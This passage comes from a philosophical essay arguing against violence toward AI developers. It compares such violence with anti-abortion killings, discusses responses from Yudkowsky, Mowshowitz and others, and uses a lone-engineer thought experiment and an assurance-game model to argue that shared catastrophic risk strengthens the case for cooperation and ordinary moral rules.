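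But predictability isn't enough by itself. A gang could publish a list of forbidden occupations and threaten only the people who work in them. Its threats would be perfectly predictable, and people could avoid them by changing jobs.

Limiting who may make rules that others must follow matters more. If one gang may enforce its views about mass death, so may every other group that is equally convinced. One group would threaten anybody who develops AI, and another would threaten anybody who delays it. A legislator voting on an AI bill could not satisfy both, however carefully she studied their rules. So people can avoid violence only if they share a way of deciding *whose* rules count, and courts and elections provide one that both losers and winners can accept. After Gunn's death, *Murder in Pensacola*, in Christianity Today, made a similar appeal to democratic order.

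Time's essay denied that Operation Rescue could give this answer, because the group had already rejected the authority of democratic laws on abortion. But people can refuse to obey one decision without making their opponents afraid for their lives. A protester who sits in front of a clinic door and lets the police carry her away has broken the law against trespass, but the doctor can still go home safely and answer her arguments the next day.

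A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a better objection, that force can be lawful without coming from the state, and state force can be lawless. When the English Parliament fought Charles I in the 1640s, it justified the war as a defense of norms the king had broken, and governments sometimes use force as capriciously as any gang. This seems right, so we should ask whether force follows rules that others can know and contest, not just whether the state is using it. A lone attacker fails this test too, because nobody else has had any say in his decision.

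The distinction also does not show that every lawful use of force is justified. A country that never signed the treaty has not accepted its rules, and bombing its data centre might kill people who had no part in the decision to build it. A clear warning makes it easier for the country to avoid such an attack, but whoever orders the attack must still show that it is necessary and proportionate.

### What violence does to trust

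*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that attacks on AI developers would destroy the cooperation that any solution requires. According to the paper, the Chinese government would probably stop dealing with any movement associated with violence, which could end the slim hope of an agreement between China and the United States. Frightened executives might speed up instead of pausing. Companies could cite security to cancel outside audits, and might treat employees who raised concerns as possible threats.

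These are forecasts, and the essay offers little evidence for them. One reader replied that a violent faction might be clearly separate from the peaceful campaign, and thought radical environmentalists had done little harm to ordinary climate activism. Another pointed out that people who favour terrorism are unlikely to come forward to correct the essay's mistakes. The author accepted this and said he had asked two AI systems to look for errors instead.

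The general worry is still reasonable, because outsiders often can't tell whether a movement's leaders wanted an attack. Yudkowsky thinks it makes sense for society to penalise a movement that seems to benefit from violence, even if its leaders condemn it. Otherwise leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. But he adds that if the penalty is too heavy, the movement's enemies gain by provoking an unstable person into attacking them. Whether leaders or enemies prompted the attack, one person can destroy trust that thousands of others have spent years building.

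### Whose beliefs should count

*What Deontological Bars?* grew out of a dispute among people who all fear AI. Some want to work with the least irresponsible companies and help them win the race, while others want to pause or ban the research. Each side worries that the other is breaking a fixed moral rule, either by supporting companies that might end the world or by starting a mass movement it can't control. Alexander concludes that neither side is currently breaking such a rule.

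*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that the answers to such questions depend on what the people involved believe and intend. An employee who thinks her company's work is safe may be wrong, but she isn't doing the same thing as someone who helps the company while expecting it to kill everyone. Similarly, a guest who accidentally drops a glass hasn't broken a rule against deliberately smashing your things.

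This view does not excuse an assassin who sincerely believes that he is saving humanity. Suppose your guest smashes the glass on purpose because he thinks it is cursed. He has broken the rule, even if he meant well. Which act he performed depends on what he intended to do, not on what he hoped to achieve by it. A man who sets out to kill the head of an AI company intends to kill, so a constraint against intentional killing applies to him whatever he believes about AI.

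The view instead gives his victim some protection. Mowshowitz urges critics of AI companies to stop calling the people who run them murderers, though he thinks they should feel free to say that AI will probably kill everyone. The distinction is sensible because saying that AI will probably kill everyone is a prediction, while calling someone a murderer implies that he has knowingly done something for which others might be entitled to use force against him. Developers who think their work will save lives don't intend a massacre. They may be reckless, and recklessness could still make them responsible for a threat, but an accuser has to show this and can't infer it from her forecast alone.

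Readers of the essay objected that people need rules because their beliefs differ. One thought that "thou shalt not kill" can no longer coordinate a community once we add an exception for anyone with a pretty good reason. The essay's author replied that people already understand the rule as a rule against *murder*, which he defined as intentional and unjustified killing. Intention causes little difficulty, since courts judge it every day. But "unjustified" is a problem, because if each person may decide from his own beliefs what justifies a killing, the killings by Hill and everyone like him will count as justified.

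*Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* rejects the related suggestion that Batman must spare the child-killers because reasonable people disagree about whether killing six-year-olds is wrong. The suggestion is absurd as a claim about what the children are owed, but disagreement matters when people decide which permissions to kill they can safely give one another. Nearly everyone agrees that killing six-year-olds is wrong, so a permission to kill in their defense threatens hardly anyone except their killers. A permission to kill in defense of whoever the defender thinks is being killed would also threaten doctors, AI developers and their critics.

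### If one killing really would work

In the cases so far, people feared a catastrophe but had no good reason to think that killing would help. Now suppose that an engineer working alone has built a machine that he thinks will cure disease, but that will kill everyone when he switches it on tomorrow. Nobody else could rebuild it, neither argument nor the police can stop him in time, and killing him would end the danger for good. Only one colleague knows all this. May she kill him?

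In this example, the argument from ineffectiveness no longer applies. Yudkowsky says we don't need "a weird upsetting conversation" about terrible acts that would save the world, because in reality they wouldn't save it, but here one of them would. The worry about wrecking a joint solution doesn't apply either, since none is needed. Mowshowitz insists that political violence would be immoral even if it were effective, and says people dwell on its ineffectiveness only because that is the less obvious point. If he is right, political violence must be wrong for some other reason.

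The colleague could be wrong, which gives her a reason not to kill that the example can't entirely remove. We know she is right because we made up the story, but she has only her evidence, like the aide who discovered the president's plan. This reason would weaken if others could examine the machine and confirm her fears. But they could then help her disable it, and she probably wouldn't need to kill anyone.

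The cooperation argument is harder to defend here than when a million lives were at stake. In that case, its defender could say that the survivors would still have a rule they could rely on, but if the colleague keeps the rule now, there will be no survivors. The defender can only say that people are safer *in advance* if nobody may claim this kind of exception, because far more people will wrongly believe that humanity depends on them than will be right.

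Whether this is true depends on what the mistaken killings do. Suppose that each mistake leads to 50 deaths, as in the citizen's case, and that the exception leads to 1,000 mistaken killings for every correct one. The mistakes then cause 50,000 deaths, while the correct killing saves 8 billion lives, so people would be safer with the exception. But if each mistaken killing also has one chance in 500 of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, we should expect the mistakes to cause two catastrophes for each one the exception prevents. Nobody knows the real numbers. One chance in 500 may be too high, though the murder of an archduke in 1914 shows how badly people can misjudge the consequences of a single death. At this extreme, the cooperation argument depends on a forecast that its defenders can't make with any confidence.

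The wrong done to the engineer doesn't depend on such forecasts. If he is blamelessly mistaken about his machine, he has a strong claim not to be killed, even if killing him would work. A similar argument against shooting doctors, published in Christianity Today, holds that preventing evils that other people have not yet committed can't outweigh the guilt of an intentional killing. An absolutist would say the same to the colleague. But for most people the engineer's claim doesn't settle the case. Most moderates would say that eight billion lives exceed any plausible threshold, so she would infringe the constraint without violating it. If the engineer is liable because he ignored clear warnings, even some absolutists could let her stop him.

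People who expect a catastrophe can therefore honestly answer the challenge by saying that they wouldn't kill even the engineer, or that they might but know of nobody in his position. On Yudkowsky's account, no AI researcher holds the one secret on which everyone's death depends. Neither answer shows that the people who give it are insincere about the danger. People in 1945 could sincerely fear nuclear war without attacking the owners of uranium mines.

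### When everyone is in danger

A catastrophe that threatens everyone differs from the exceptional round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which high stakes tempted both players to defect. Suppose that two rival governments each control an industry that could destroy both countries, and that the disaster will happen unless *both* shut the industry down. Shutting down costs a government *c*, and avoiding the disaster is worth *V* to it. Let *t* be the chance that the other government shuts down. A government that shuts down can expect *tV* − *c*. If it carries on, the disaster happens whatever the other one does, and we can count that as zero. Shutting down is therefore better when

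*t* > *c*/*V*.

If *c* is 10 and *V* is 20, each government has to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will stop. If *V* is 1,000, just over 1 per cent is enough. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither side can gain by carrying on while the other stops, so higher stakes make cooperation easier.

High stakes also make trust more valuable. Suppose an assassination makes each government more suspicious and lowers *t* by five percentage points. A government that is ready to shut down then loses 1 when *V* is 20 and 50 when *V* is 1,000. In a case like this, high stakes therefore strengthen the reason to follow ordinary moral rules instead of overriding it, because the more people have to lose together, the more they need to rely on one another.

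Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. Although the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, they worked together to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war. Yudkowsky recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could prevent every country from acquiring nuclear weapons, but they were wrong, at least for several decades.

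This argument requires both sides to *believe* that the danger is shared. If one government thinks AI is safe and will make it rich, it has good reason to carry on while its rival stops, and raising the actual stakes won't change its mind. The first task is then to persuade it, and violence is unlikely to help. The argument also doesn't help Hill's critics. Most people who defend abortion don't think it endangers them or anybody else, so they and its opponents have no common disaster to avert.

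This argument fails completely where no joint action is possible. If the other side will never stop, or there is no time left to ask, *t* is already zero and an attack can't lower it. The case against killing must then rest on the chance of error, people's need to be safe from one another in the rest of their lives, and the claims of the victim. A desperate person may decide too quickly that she is in this position, since one rejected proposal can look like proof that all of them will fail. If she then attacks, she may end a chance of joint action that still existed.

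Even when joint action is hopeless, killing someone would rarely help. Agreement is usually hard because many people in many places could each cause the disaster, so killing one of them would change very little. A single killing could be enough only if the danger depended on one person, such as an officer who has gone mad and is about to launch a nuclear missile by himself. The soldiers beside him could shoot him if they had no other way to stop him, and even people who disagreed with them about everything else would understand why.
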